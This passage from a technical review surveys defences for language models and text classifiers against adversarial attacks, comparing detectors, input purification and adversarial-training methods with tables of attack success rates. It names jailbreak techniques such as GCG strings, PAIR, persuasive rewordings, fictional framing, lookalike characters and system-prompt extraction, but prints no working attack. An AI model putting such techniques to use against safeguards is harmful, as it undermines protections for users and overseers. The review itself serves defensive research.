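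Zhu and colleagues tested four word-swapping attacks on BERT classifiers for three datasets. The table shows some of the detection rates with each detector's threshold set to wrongly flag 10% of clean texts. WDR detects attacks by removing each word in turn and measuring how the classifier's scores change. TF-adj is a version of TextFooler with stricter rules on grammar and fluency.

| Dataset | Attack | Perplexity | WDR | RTD-Guard |
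|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | TextFooler | 69.5% | 96.5% | 97.5% |
| AG News | BAE | 23.0% | 91.4% | 98.1% |
| IMDB | PWWS | 33.3% | 92.5% | 98.1% |
| IMDB | TF-adj | 24.6% | 98.2% | 96.3% |
| Yelp | TF-adj | 13.9% | 100% | 100% |

Against the most fluent word swaps, the perplexity filter did little better than flagging texts at random. RTD-Guard's detection rate was the best or joint best in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and attack, and never fell below 96%. It even detected BAE attacks, whose swaps fit their context.

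A false alarm rate of 10% is high for most uses. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are adversarial, RTD-Guard would catch about 98 of them and wrongly flag 990 clean ones, so about nine in ten alarms would be false. A developer can choose a stricter threshold using clean texts alone, but RTD-Guard would then miss more attacks.

RTD-Guard needs only two queries to the classifier. It checked 2,444 news items in 35.3 seconds, compared with 384.1 seconds for WDR. The classifier alone, however, took 8.9 seconds. Using a much smaller discriminator cut RTD-Guard's time to 28.8 seconds, but it then caught only 90.9% of BAE's attacks on AG News.

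Zhu and colleagues call the design attack-agnostic, but it targets replaced words, and they tested it only against attacks that replace words. They left out character edits because spell-checkers often remove them, and rewritten sentences because such attacks succeed less often. A fluent paraphrase may contain no word that looks replaced, and masking five tokens may not undo an inserted paragraph. The tests didn't include an attacker who knows about the detector and picks only swaps that the discriminator accepts. The discriminator used in the tests works only in English, and Zhu and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work.

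### Purification: rewriting the input

A detector's false alarms matter less if the system can clean a suspicious text instead of rejecting it. Purification tries to remove the attack by rewriting the input while keeping its meaning. Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase each request before passing it to a chat model. The table shows how often three early chat models then gave harmful answers.

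| Model | GCG | GCG, paraphrased | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removed almost all of the attack's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It did little for Alpaca, because Alpaca answered nearly every harmful request even without the attack. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality scores of answers to ordinary requests by about 10% to 15%.

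A milder change splits words into smaller tokens than usual without altering the text. It reduced GCG's success rate on Vicuna only from 79% to 52%. With no attack, it raised the share of harmful requests that Vicuna answered from 6% to 11%. Safety training had evidently not prepared the model for harmful requests split in this way.

Both methods rely on the attack depending on exact wording or tokens. A GCG string does, but a fictional framing survives a faithful paraphrase. An attacker can also target the paraphraser. When Jain and colleagues gave the attack full access to the paraphrasing model, it found an input that the model turned back into a working adversarial string. They expect this to be much harder when the paraphraser is secret.

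For classifiers, purification usually means masking some words and having a language model fill the gaps. Given "The acting is simply ___", the language model may replace the attacker's unusual synonym with a common word. It may instead supply a word with the opposite meaning, so *MaskPure* repeats the process with different random masks and combines the results. The language model receives only the unmasked words, so the counting argument for masked copies applies here too.

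Filling in the masked words gives the classifier complete sentences, but it didn't improve the trade-off between accuracy and robustness on AG News. With 60% of the words masked, both MaskPure and RanMASK could withstand two changed words in more than half of the texts, with accuracies of 94.0% and 95.7% respectively. MaskPure also reports a certificate against one changed word when only 10% of the words are masked. Counting copies can't justify that certificate, because the changed word would remain in 90% of them.

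DiffuseDef purifies the hidden representation instead of the text. It adds random noise to the vectors between the encoder and the classifier, removes the noise step by step with a trained denoiser, and averages several results. In *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) describe its accuracy under common attacks as the best reported for such methods. But they found no test of DiffuseDef, MaskPure or similar defences in which the attacker computes gradients through the purifier. Researchers have already run such attacks on image purifiers.

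## What does adversarial training add to an attack-agnostic method?

A developer can combine adversarial training with an attack-agnostic method, though most of the comparisons so far treat the two as rivals. In the few experiments that test a combination properly, it usually resists attacks better than either method alone. The evidence is clearest for MVP, the method that keeps a model's word-prediction head. For chat models, training on text attacks as well as embedding perturbations greatly reduced the share of harmful requests for which at least one attack could make the model comply, though much of that gain is against attacks that resemble the training examples.

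### Ways to combine two defences

The simplest way to combine adversarial training with an attack-agnostic method is to add their losses, so that every training step optimises both. The developer then has to choose how to weight each loss.

A developer can also change the model's architecture, as PURE does, and train the changed model on adversarial inputs. If the developer finds those inputs by attacking the changed model, training concentrates on the weaknesses that remain.

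When two defences are trained one after the other, the second can undo the first, because its loss does nothing to preserve what the model has already learned.

Routing keeps the defences in separate models and adds a component that picks a model for each input. The defences can't interfere with each other during training, but running several models takes more computing resources, and an attacker can target the router as well as the models.

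### The four-model design

To find out what each defence contributes, a researcher needs four models: one with neither defence, one with adversarial training alone, one with the attack-agnostic method alone, and one with both. The researcher should train all four on the same data for the same number of steps, and run the attack afresh against each.

Suppose an attack succeeds 80% of the time against the plain model, 60% with an attack-agnostic method, 50% with adversarial training and 40% with both. The separate gains are 20 and 30 points. If they simply added up, the success rate with both would be

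$$80-20-30=30\%.$$

The measured rate is 40%, so the gains overlap by 10 points. Adversarial training lowers the plain model's rate by 30 points, but it lowers the rate by only 20 points when the model already has the attack-agnostic method. The combination still has the lowest rate of the four. A researcher who tested only the plain model and the combination would see a 40-point gain and couldn't tell which part produced it.

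An overlap is hard to measure because it depends on four rates, each of which is uncertain. If each rate in the example came from 100 independent requests, the overlap would have a standard error of about 9 points, so an overlap of 10 points could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 requests, the standard error would be 3 points.

The size of the overlap also depends on whether reductions are measured in percentage points or as proportions. In the example, the attack-agnostic method leaves 60/80 of the successful attacks and adversarial training leaves 50/80. Multiplying the original 80% rate by both fractions gives a predicted rate of 37.5% with both defences, which reduces the overlap to 2.5 points.

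*DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-model test on a classifier that detects AI-generated text. Attackers try to evade such detectors by, for example, replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets or inserting invisible characters. One defence kept attacked texts in the training data, and the other cleaned up unusual characters before the detector read a text. The table shows the share of AI-generated texts detected when the detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written texts.

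| Training data | Input not cleaned | Input cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| Without these attacks | 79.48% | 94.52% |
| With these attacks | 93.78% | 96.57% |

Training on attacked texts raised the detection rate by 14.3 points without cleaning but only 2 points with it. The gains from cleaning and from attacked training data had to overlap, because adding them together would predict a detection rate of 108.8%. The 2-point gain could be chance, because each figure comes from one training run, and three runs of a single configuration differed by up to 10.7 points. The models trained without these attacks also saw about 35% fewer texts from the main dataset.

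Mady and colleagues designed cleaning for these character tricks, so it isn't attack-agnostic here. The example still shows why two defences that fix the same weakness add little to each other.

### Does adversarial training improve MVP?

MVP offers a better test because it uses no information about attacks. Raman, Maini and colleagues trained all four versions of RoBERTa-base in *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (2023). Their adversarial training took a single gradient step on the embeddings, so it also used none of the text attacks in the test. The table shows accuracy under attack on 1,000 test examples, averaged over three training runs. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage.

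| Dataset | Attack | Neither | Adversarial training | MVP | Both | Predicted by adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | TextFooler | 28.2% | 39.0% | 42.9% | 52.2% | 53.7% |
| BoolQ | Misspellings | 42.9% | 47.4% | 51.6% | 59.7% | 56.1% |
| SST2 | TextFooler | 40.2% | 44.0% | 46.9% | 53.8% | 50.7% |
| SST2 | Misspellings | 45.2% | 49.3% | 50.5% | 54.9% | 54.6% |
| AG News | TextFooler | 42.9% | 47.7% | 51.5% | 62.7% | 56.3% |
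| AG News | Misspellings | 76.8% | 78.6% | 82.7% | 86.6% | 84.5% |

Raman and colleagues also used two other word-swapping attacks, giving 12 combinations of dataset and attack. The model with both defences did best in all 12. Its accuracy was on average 1.5 points higher than the sum of the separate gains predicts, so there is no sign that the gains generally overlap. Adversarial training added 2 to 11 points to MVP's accuracy under attack and barely changed its clean accuracy.

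The gains from the two methods may add up because the methods address different weaknesses. MVP's advantage disappeared when the models started without pre-training and shrank sharply when Raman and colleagues added randomly initialised weights. This suggests MVP mainly protects what the model learned in pre-training. Adversarial training instead makes the model's answer less sensitive to small shifts in the embeddings.

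The absolute figures probably overstate the robustness of all four models. The undefended model did far better on SST2 under TextFooler than BERT did in the PURE experiments, so the attack probably had less freedom to change the text. However, some of the remaining errors may not reflect a weakness in the model. People were also 11% less accurate when labelling the attacked texts, so some attacks had probably changed the meaning.

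All four attacks make small edits, so the experiment doesn't test whether the gain extends to paraphrases or inserted sentences.

### PURE against augmented training data

Wang and colleagues compared PURE, which deletes the dominant direction of a sentence's representation, with ordinary fine-tuning on SST2 data that included adversarial examples, but they did not test a model with both defences in this comparison. They added one to four altered copies of each training sentence, so the largest dataset was five times the original size. BERT-base generally became more robust as the dataset grew, but the improvement levelled off at four to five times the original size. None of these models had an average performance drop as small as PURE's 58.35%.

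This comparison suggests that a developer who has to choose between PURE and adversarial training should choose PURE, at least for this model and these attacks. It doesn't show whether PURE would also benefit from adversarial examples.

FreeLB, which trains on perturbed embeddings, reduced the average drop on SST2 from 81.73% to 75.29% when used alone, an improvement of 6.4 points. PURE alone reduced it by 23.4 points. If these improvements were additive, a model with both would have an average drop of 51.9%. A drop near 58% would mean that FreeLB adds almost nothing to PURE.

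If PURE works by removing the cue that is easiest to attack, adversarial training may already discourage the model from relying on that cue, so the two methods' gains would overlap. If PURE leaves other weaknesses, adversarial training could find and repair them.

### RIFT: adversarial training without forgetting

Adversarial training can benefit from a constraint that uses no attack information. In *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021) argue that adversarial fine-tuning makes a model forget useful things it learned in pre-training. As evidence, they show that the weights move steadily away from their pre-trained values, and end up further away when training puts more emphasis on robustness.

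Their method, RIFT (Robust Informative Fine-Tuning), adds a term that ties the model to its pre-trained version:

$$L=-\log q(y\mid x)+\beta\,\text{KL}\big(q(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid\hat x)\big)+\alpha L_{\text{info}} .$$

Here *q* gives the model's label probabilities and *x̂* is the altered version of *x* that changes them most. The first two terms are adversarial training. They reward the right label for the original text and similar predictions for the altered one. The last term is

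$$L_{\text{info}}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{f(\hat s_i,t_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{f(\hat s_i,t_j)}},$$

leaving out a constant. The vector *ŝ*ᵢ is the new model's representation of the altered text *i*, *t*ᵢ is the frozen pre-trained model's representation of the original, and *f* scores how well two representations match. All *N* texts have the same label. The loss is therefore small when each altered text still resembles its own original more than it resembles other texts of the same class.

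Suppose *N* is 4. If all the scores are equal, the loss is log 4, or 1.39. If each text's score with its own original is 3 higher than its other scores, the loss falls to 0.14.

The table shows results for BERT on the IMDB film reviews. The Genetic attack, like PWWS, swaps words for synonyms.

| Training | Under Genetic | Under PWWS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 38.1% | 40.7% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 74.8% | 68.3% |
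| RIFT | 77.2% | 70.1% |

RIFT improved on adversarial fine-tuning in all eight combinations of dataset, model and attack, by 0.9 to 3.2 points. Most of the robustness on IMDB evidently comes from adversarial training. Dong and colleagues didn't attack a model that had only the term against forgetting, so we can't calculate how much its effect overlaps with that of adversarial training.

The robustness came with a large drop in clean accuracy on IMDB, from 93.1% for the ordinary model to 78.3% for RIFT. It is unclear how much smaller this drop is than with adversarial fine-tuning, because the paper gives that method's clean accuracy as 74.6% in one table and 78.1% in another. The 74.6% figure is below the same model's accuracy under attack, so those two figures can't refer to the same reviews.

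Synonym swaps are also a seen type of attack in these results, because the adversarial training blends the vectors of synonyms, and Dong and colleagues chose α and the stopping point by accuracy under attack.

### MixAT: perturbing the embeddings of rewritten requests

Chat models trained with continuous adversarial training (CAT) resist appended strings much better than they resist rewritten requests. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) added rewritten requests to the training.

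They compared two ways of doing so. Let *R*(*x*) be the set of persuasive rewordings of a harmful request *x*, and *B*(*x*, ε) the ball of small perturbations around its embeddings. The simpler version, DualAT, switches between the two and so trains on

$$R(x)\cup B(x,\varepsilon).$$

MixAT instead perturbs the embeddings of the rewordings:

$$\{x'+\delta : x'\in R(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon\}.$$

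Given five rewordings of a request, DualAT trains on bounded perturbations around the original request and on the five rewordings themselves, while MixAT trains on bounded perturbations around each rewording. In practice, half of MixAT's training batches also use perturbations around the original requests.

The table shows attack success rates for Zephyr-7B on 40 harmful requests. "Any attack" counts a request as broken if at least one of the attacks, or the plain request, succeeded. The last column shows the share of risky-sounding but harmless requests that the model answered.

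| Training | GCG | PAIR | Persuasion | Any attack | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 97.5% | 87.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| CAT | 12.5% | 55% | 25% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Rewordings only | 55% | 15% | 2.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| DualAT | 10% | 15% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 15% | 74.0% |

If the separate gains added up, at least one attack would succeed 45% of the time. The rate was 22.5% for DualAT and 15% for MixAT, so the two kinds of training seem to reinforce each other. Against GCG or PAIR alone, however, the gains overlap, since adding them would give a success rate below zero.

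The difference comes from how the "any attack" figure works. CAT alone leaves the model open to PAIR, and training on rewordings alone leaves it open to GCG. An attacker who can try every attack uses whichever weakness remains, so each defence seems to achieve little without the other.

MixAT also had much lower "any attack" rates than CAT on three other models: 25% versus 82.5% for Llama-3-8B, 15% versus 92.5% for Qwen2.5-14B, and 7.5% versus 82.5% for Qwen2.5-32B. It mostly improved resistance to rewritten requests. Against GCG, MixAT did worse than CAT on Llama-3, the same on two models and slightly better on the fourth. PAIR wasn't used in training, but it is closely related to the attack that was, because both rewrite requests.

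MixAT trained for fewer steps than CAT, and training Zephyr cost about $11 with MixAT compared with $20 with CAT. MixAT preserved usefulness less well on Llama-3 than on Zephyr. The share of harmless requests that Llama-3 answered fell from 98.0% without extra training to 40.0% with MixAT and 48.4% with CAT.

MixAT generates its adversarial inputs during training. When Dékány and colleagues prepared them all in advance using the original model, the "any attack" rate rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama-3. (The paper gives Zephyr's rate with MixAT as both 12.5% and 15%, a difference of one request.) The augmented datasets in the PURE comparison were also fixed in advance, so adversarial training may be able to do more than that comparison showed.

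### Distributional adversarial training: more varied requests

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) address a similar weakness in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. A model may resist an elaborate optimised string but answer the same harmful request when it is rephrased in the past tense. They argue that earlier methods search thoroughly for attacks around each training request but train on too few kinds of request.

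In their terms, the quantity to minimise is the population robust risk,

$$R_{\text{pop}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\Big[\max_{\delta}L(x+\delta,y)\Big],$$

where *q* is the real distribution of harmful answers *y* and the prompts *x* that lead to them. Training can't measure this directly. It uses a limited dataset, with risk *R*ₑₘₚ, and a search that may miss the worst perturbation, which gives a lower estimate *R̂*. The total error splits into two parts:

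$$R_{\text{pop}}-\hat R=(R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{emp}})+(R_{\text{emp}}-\hat R).$$

The first bracket is the approximation error, which comes from prompts missing from the dataset. The second is the optimisation error, which comes from perturbations that the search failed to find. CAT reduces the optimisation error. Distributional adversarial training (DAT), published in February 2026, is also designed to reduce the approximation error.

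DAT gets its extra prompts from a diffusion language model, which can generate a prompt to fit a given answer. For each harmful behaviour, Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that worked best against the model they wanted to defend. They then applied CAT to the resulting 1,600 prompts.

#### What does the fidelity bound guarantee?

Hu and colleagues prove that if the loss always lies between −*M* and *M*, then

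$$|R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{diff}}|\le 2M\varepsilon .$$

*R*_diff is the risk on prompts from the diffusion model. Here ε is the total variation distance between the real and generated prompts for a harmful answer, averaged over harmful answers, not a perturbation size. Total variation distance is the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. For each harmful answer, moving that share changes the average loss by at most 2*M* times the share, because no two losses differ by more than 2*M*. Averaging over the harmful answers gives the bound 2*M*ε. With *M* = 5 and ε = 0.1, the two risks differ by at most 1.

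The bound is useful only if ε is small, and Hu and colleagues don't measure ε. At ε = 1, the bound is 2*M*, which holds for any two sets of prompts. Keeping only the 16 most effective prompts also changes the distribution, so the training data no longer follow the distribution in the theorem.

To support the theory, Hu and colleagues report that increasing the number of prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 cut the success rate of generated prompts from 54% to 22%. The experiment shows that variety helps, but it doesn't test the bound, because ε describes how realistic the generator is and doesn't change with the number of prompts drawn from it.

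#### Results against earlier methods

The table shows attack success rates for Llama-3-8B on 100 harmful requests. Best-of-N tries 1,000 randomly altered versions of each request. "Repeated" sends the unaltered request 1,000 times, and "Generated" uses prompts from the diffusion method.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Repeated | Generated | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% |
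| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Generated prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT (both) | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% |

The first four rows are a complete four-model test. Adding the separate gains predicts a 76% success rate for any attack, but DAT reduced it to 36%. As with MixAT, each part addresses a weakness that the other leaves. CAT stops Best-of-N, and training on generated prompts makes attacks that use such prompts much less successful. The combination did slightly worse than training without perturbations against generated prompts alone, with a success rate of 32% compared with 23%.

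DAT also did much better than latent adversarial training and circuit breakers, which both had "any attack" rates of 94%. But DAT's training prompts come from the same method as the test prompts, so generated prompts are a seen attack for DAT and an unseen one for the earlier methods.

The table allows a rough comparison without them. The combined success rate for the other four tests lies between the highest single rate and the sum of the four, which gives 13% to 17% for CAT, 8% to 18% for DAT and 4% to 10% for MixAT with GCG. The ranges for CAT and DAT overlap, so on Llama-3 there is no clear evidence that DAT improves on CAT outside the attack it trained on.

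On Qwen2.5-14B, the same calculation gives 14% to 34% for CAT and 5% to 8% for DAT, which does suggest a wider gain. However, DAT searched for perturbations for 40 steps on this model and CAT for only 20, so the varied prompts may not be the only reason for the gain. MixAT with GCG did as well as DAT on these four tests, at 5% to 7%, although it had trained on GCG.

DAT also did little against the code-based attack in Chen and colleagues' tests.

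DAT left usefulness at about CAT's level. On Llama-3, both models answered 46.4% of harmless but risky-sounding requests, compared with 66.0% for the original.

### Routing between separately defended models

Abouzaid and colleagues combined three versions of Llama-3-8B but kept their training separate. One rejects an input when the entropy of its first output token, a measure of uncertainty, is too high. Another was trained to label its answers as sure or unsure. The third uses PURE-style deletion. A small neural network selects a model based on 31 measurements from the input and the three models.

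The June 2026 results can't show what adversarial training would add to PURE, because the system doesn't use it and FreeLB, an adversarial training method, was tested only as a competitor. Under attack, FreeLB did worse than no defence on two of the four question sets. A router could still include an adversarially trained model.

The table compares the router with the PURE-style model, which answers every input. The router's accuracy counts only the inputs it answers, so the last column multiplies that accuracy by the share of attacked inputs it answered.

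| Dataset | PURE-style accuracy | Router's accuracy when answering | Router's refusals | Router's correct share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 76.25% | 89.38% | 81.11% | 16.9% |
| HotpotQA | 76.30% | 79.85% | 89.96% | 8.0% |
| CSQA | 70.54% | 87.20% | 86.47% | 11.8% |
| SIQA | 75.51% | 94.06% | 96.81% | 3.0% |

The router is far worse than the PURE-style model alone by the usual definition of accuracy under attack. Refusing can still be safer where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, but it lets an attacker block the service by adding a few typos to other people's questions.

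The attack success rates don't settle this question. On HotpotQA, the attack success rate against the router is 10.00% and the router's refusal rate is 89.96%, as if every question it answered had been a successful attack. Yet it reportedly got about 80% of those answers right.

Abouzaid and colleagues describe the router's structure but not its training examples. If these included inputs altered by the test attacks, those attacks don't count as unseen. One of the 31 measurements is the change in meaning between the original and the altered text. A real defender doesn't have the original text, so a router that uses this measurement has information in the test that it wouldn't have in practice. This could explain how it refused 86.47% of attacked CSQA questions but only 0.08% of clean ones.

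The PURE-style model's own gain is also hard to interpret. It scored 81.65% on clean FEVER claims, compared with 51.76% for the undefended model. Deleting a direction slightly lowered clean accuracy in most of the original PURE experiments, so a 30-point rise suggests the undefended model wasn't a fair control.

### Why can one kind of robustness cost another?

A classifier that stops relying on one cue has to rely more on others, which a different attack may be able to change. Suppose a model classifies film reviews using two cues, one vulnerable to typos and the other to synonym swaps. Each cue is worth +1 in a positive review, and an attack can lower the cue it targets to −1.5. The model takes a weighted average of the cues and labels the review "positive" if the average is above zero.

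| Weights (typo cue, synonym cue) | Score under typos | Score under synonym swaps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3 | −0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 0.50 | −1.00 |

The model in the top row resists synonym swaps but not typos. Training against typos moves weight to the other cue, and the model loses its resistance to synonym swaps. No choice of weights for these two cues resists both attacks, because each weight would have to be below 0.4 while the two add up to 1. If the model could learn a third cue that neither attack affects, equal weights would give a score of 0.17 under either attack. A combination of defences can therefore resist both attacks if it helps the model find new cues, but not if it only reweights the same ones.

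Real models show similar trade-offs. When Dékány and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B only on reworded requests, the success rate of persuasion fell from 60% to 35%, but AutoDAN's rose from 17.5% to 55% (from 7 to 22 of 40 requests). On the three other models, though, the same training lowered AutoDAN's success rate.

Limited training time can also cause trade-offs. Dékány and colleagues found that training on a high share of reworded requests could make models more vulnerable to plain ones, because the training then included too few plain requests. When Mady and colleagues trained their detector on about six times as many attacked texts, it gained only 0.55 points on the benchmark those texts came from, and detection fell by 3.42 points on another dataset, which contains no character tricks.

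*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports a milder trade-off in models that score texts, such as those that rank search results. Models that combined several kinds of adversarial training were generally the most robust, but a model trained against a single attack sometimes resisted that attack better. For example, a ranking model trained on HotFlip, a gradient-based token-swapping attack, resisted HotFlip better than the combined model. Models trained on inserted sentences were also slightly better at resisting sentence insertion.

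## How is robustness to unseen attacks measured?

To measure robustness to unseen attacks, researchers keep some attacks out of a defence's design, training and tuning, then run them against the finished model. The score depends heavily on which attacks they hold out, how many tries the attacker gets and how they combine the results.

The practice of measuring robustness to unseen attacks comes largely from image recognition. Kang, Sun and colleagues objected in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) that defenders usually trained and tested image classifiers on the same kind of tiny pixel change, although real attackers could use other kinds. They defined an unforeseen attack as one that the defence's designer doesn't know about and that doesn't change the input's true label.

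### What makes an attack unseen?

A test attack can differ from the training attacks in its string, its template, its family or its goal.

| What is new | In training | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| String | A request with a meaningless string attached | The same request with another string from the same search |
| Template | A request inside a spy story | A request inside a stage play |
| Family | Fictional framing | Translation into a rare language |
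| Goal | Fictional framing that asks for help with fraud | Fictional framing that asks for help with a weapon |

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) classifies harms and attack techniques separately, because an attacker can use any technique to seek any harm. A defence may therefore resist new techniques for familiar harms and still fail on a new harm. Deciding what counts as a new family takes some judgement. The classification has four families, eight categories and 17 mechanisms, so a team that holds out one mechanism may still train on the one most similar to it.

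Testing a defence only on new prompts from its training datasets is a weak test of robustness to unseen attacks. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained simple classifiers to detect malicious prompts from a chat model's hidden representations, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The score was the AUC, the chance that a classifier rates a random malicious prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin tested on whole datasets left out of training, which means the share of pairs ranked wrongly rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

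Eleven of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a classifier can do well by recognising the dataset. A second classifier trained to identify the dataset was right 96.6% of the time. Holding out an attack type doesn't remove this shortcut if the held-out prompts come from the same datasets as the training prompts. Fomin points out that they did for TaskTracker, an earlier detector.

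A large test set can also contain very little variety. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) describes a released set of jailbreaks that all contain the same request and differ mainly in the string attached to it. The researchers replaced the set with 850 different requests, each with its own string.

The choice of training attacks sometimes makes little difference to how well a defence works. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports a defence that adjusts selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. It rejected 96.4% of attacks on average when trained only on plain harmful requests, and 96.6% when human-written jailbreaks and GCG strings were added to the training data. Both versions refused about 10% of requests in a test for excessive refusal, so some of the protection may come from a general tendency to refuse.

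### Are later jailbreaks really new?

Researchers can also split attacks by date, developing a defence with earlier attacks and testing it on later ones. This resembles deployment, where a model encounters jailbreaks devised after its release. But a later attack may simply combine older techniques, such as fictional framing and translation.

In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) propose that most new jailbreaks are of this kind. They analysed 32 attack papers published over two years. An automated pipeline extracted the "skills" each attack used and compressed them into a smaller dictionary of basic skills, which language models described in plain words. The researchers tested whether a few earlier skills could account for an attack outside the dictionary.

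Dictionary learning, the general technique, approximates an item *x* as

$$x\approx\sum_j a_jd_j ,$$

where each *d*ⱼ is a dictionary entry and most of the weights *a*ⱼ are zero. If an attack needs only two or three entries for a close match, it is largely a recombination of them.

Dabas and colleagues found that such combinations explained unseen attacks well, and kept improving as the dictionary covered more skills. The improvement alone is weak evidence, because a larger dictionary can always match an item at least as well by giving the extra entries zero weight. The evidence would be more convincing if the same dictionary matched harmless prompts poorly.

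Their training method, Adversarial Skill Compositional Training (ASCoT), provides a more practical test. It trains a model on varied combinations of basic skills instead of on individual past attacks. ASCoT substantially improved robustness to unseen attacks, including multi-turn jailbreaks, and kept refusals of harmless requests low. Covering more skills helped more than adding data alone. Similarly, more varied prompts in distributional adversarial training reduced the success of generated attacks.

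ASCoT is attack-agnostic only in the weakest sense, since its skills come from known attacks. If new jailbreaks mostly recombine known skills, as hypothesised, a test on recent jailbreaks mostly measures resistance to new combinations of those skills. It gives little information about an attack that depends on a skill nobody has used before.

### Leaving out a family

In leave-one-family-out testing, researchers train a defence on every attack family except one, test it on that family, and repeat the process until each family has been the held-out one. They can compare each result with a model trained on all the families:

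$$\text{gap}_f=\text{accuracy}_f(\text{trained on all})-\text{accuracy}_f(\text{trained without }f).$$

Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, used a simpler version with one fixed split. They trained a BERT spam detector on ordinary messages plus two attacks, one inserting letters into words and the other inserting invisible characters. They tested it on seven other attacks and compared it with a detector trained on both visible and invisible attacks. The table shows the share of spam messages each detector caught.

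| Held-out attack | No attacks in training | Two attacks in training | Full adversarial training | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces inside words | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% | 2.3 points |
| Reordered text | 86.5% | 94.2% | 98.2% | 4.0 points |
| Look-alike characters | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% | 19.8 points |

The gap was at most 0.3 points on the other four attacks, which delete, swap or replace characters or words. Salman and colleagues conclude that robustness transfers almost completely within a class of attack, but much less to attacks that change how the text is encoded, such as by substituting look-alike characters.

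The gaps make the evidence for that conclusion look clearer than it is. The ordinary detector already caught at least 94% of the spam altered by the five related attacks, so there was little room for a gap. Training on two attacks achieved half of the possible improvement on spaces and two thirds on look-alikes, where the gap was largest.

The interpretation of the results also depends on how attacks are grouped. The researchers count word replacement as related to letter insertion, although most classifications separate word-level from character-level attacks. They also put look-alike characters in a different class from invisible characters, which were in the training data. If both are grouped as changes that a reader cannot see, the 19.8-point gap is a failure within a family of attacks seen in training.

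The model trained on more attacks isn't always the upper limit. It caught 94.6% of messages with invisible characters, while the detector trained on two attacks caught 98.7%. The test set was also small: the paper reports 300 spam messages, though the percentages fit 392. With either size, the 2.3-point gap is fewer than ten messages.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a detector for prompts designed to make a chatbot reveal its hidden instructions. The evaluation held out each of four attack families in turn, and the detector caught an average of 99.98% of the unseen attacks with no false alarms. However, the harmless test prompts came from the same pool as the harmless training prompts, and Fomin's results suggest that such a detector might do worse on harmless prompts from elsewhere.

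It also matters which part of the defence the held-out attacks could have influenced. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) used the other attack families only to choose the detector's alarm threshold. Even so, holding out a family shrank the method's lead over a windowed perplexity filter to a tie or a slight deficit at the method's standard setting. The comparison somewhat favoured the filter, which could use its best window length for each held-out family.

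### Testing at several strengths

A single accuracy figure for an unseen attack can mislead if the attack is too weak to do damage or so strong that it defeats every model. Kang and colleagues therefore tested image classifiers against six held-out attacks at six strengths each. The attacks included warping the image, compressing it in a harmful way and adding artificial fog or snow. One model that seemed to resist weak warping failed against stronger warping.

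For each attack *A*, they calculated

$$\text{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)} .$$

Acc is the defended model's accuracy at strength εₖ, and ATA is the best accuracy a standard model reached after training against that attack. If the six Acc values add up to 180 points and the corresponding ATA values to 360, the score is 50. Dividing by ATA stops an unusually strong attack from dominating the comparison. The final score is the mean over the six unseen attacks.

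The table shows results for models trained on one attack, which changes every pixel by up to a set limit. The last two columns are UAR scores.

| Limit in training | Clean accuracy | Seen attack | Six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Moderate training helped against all the attacks together. Stronger training raised the score on the seen attack but lowered it on the unseen ones. Testing on the seen attack alone would have made the model trained at 32 look better than the model trained at 4, which was more broadly robust.

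Researchers can vary the strength of a text attack by limiting the number of words it may change, how similar each replacement must be to the original, or how many queries it may make. No single one of these limits is equivalent to the size of pixel changes in an image attack. Few of the text defences described so far have reported results across a range of such limits.

### Average, worst attack or every attack?

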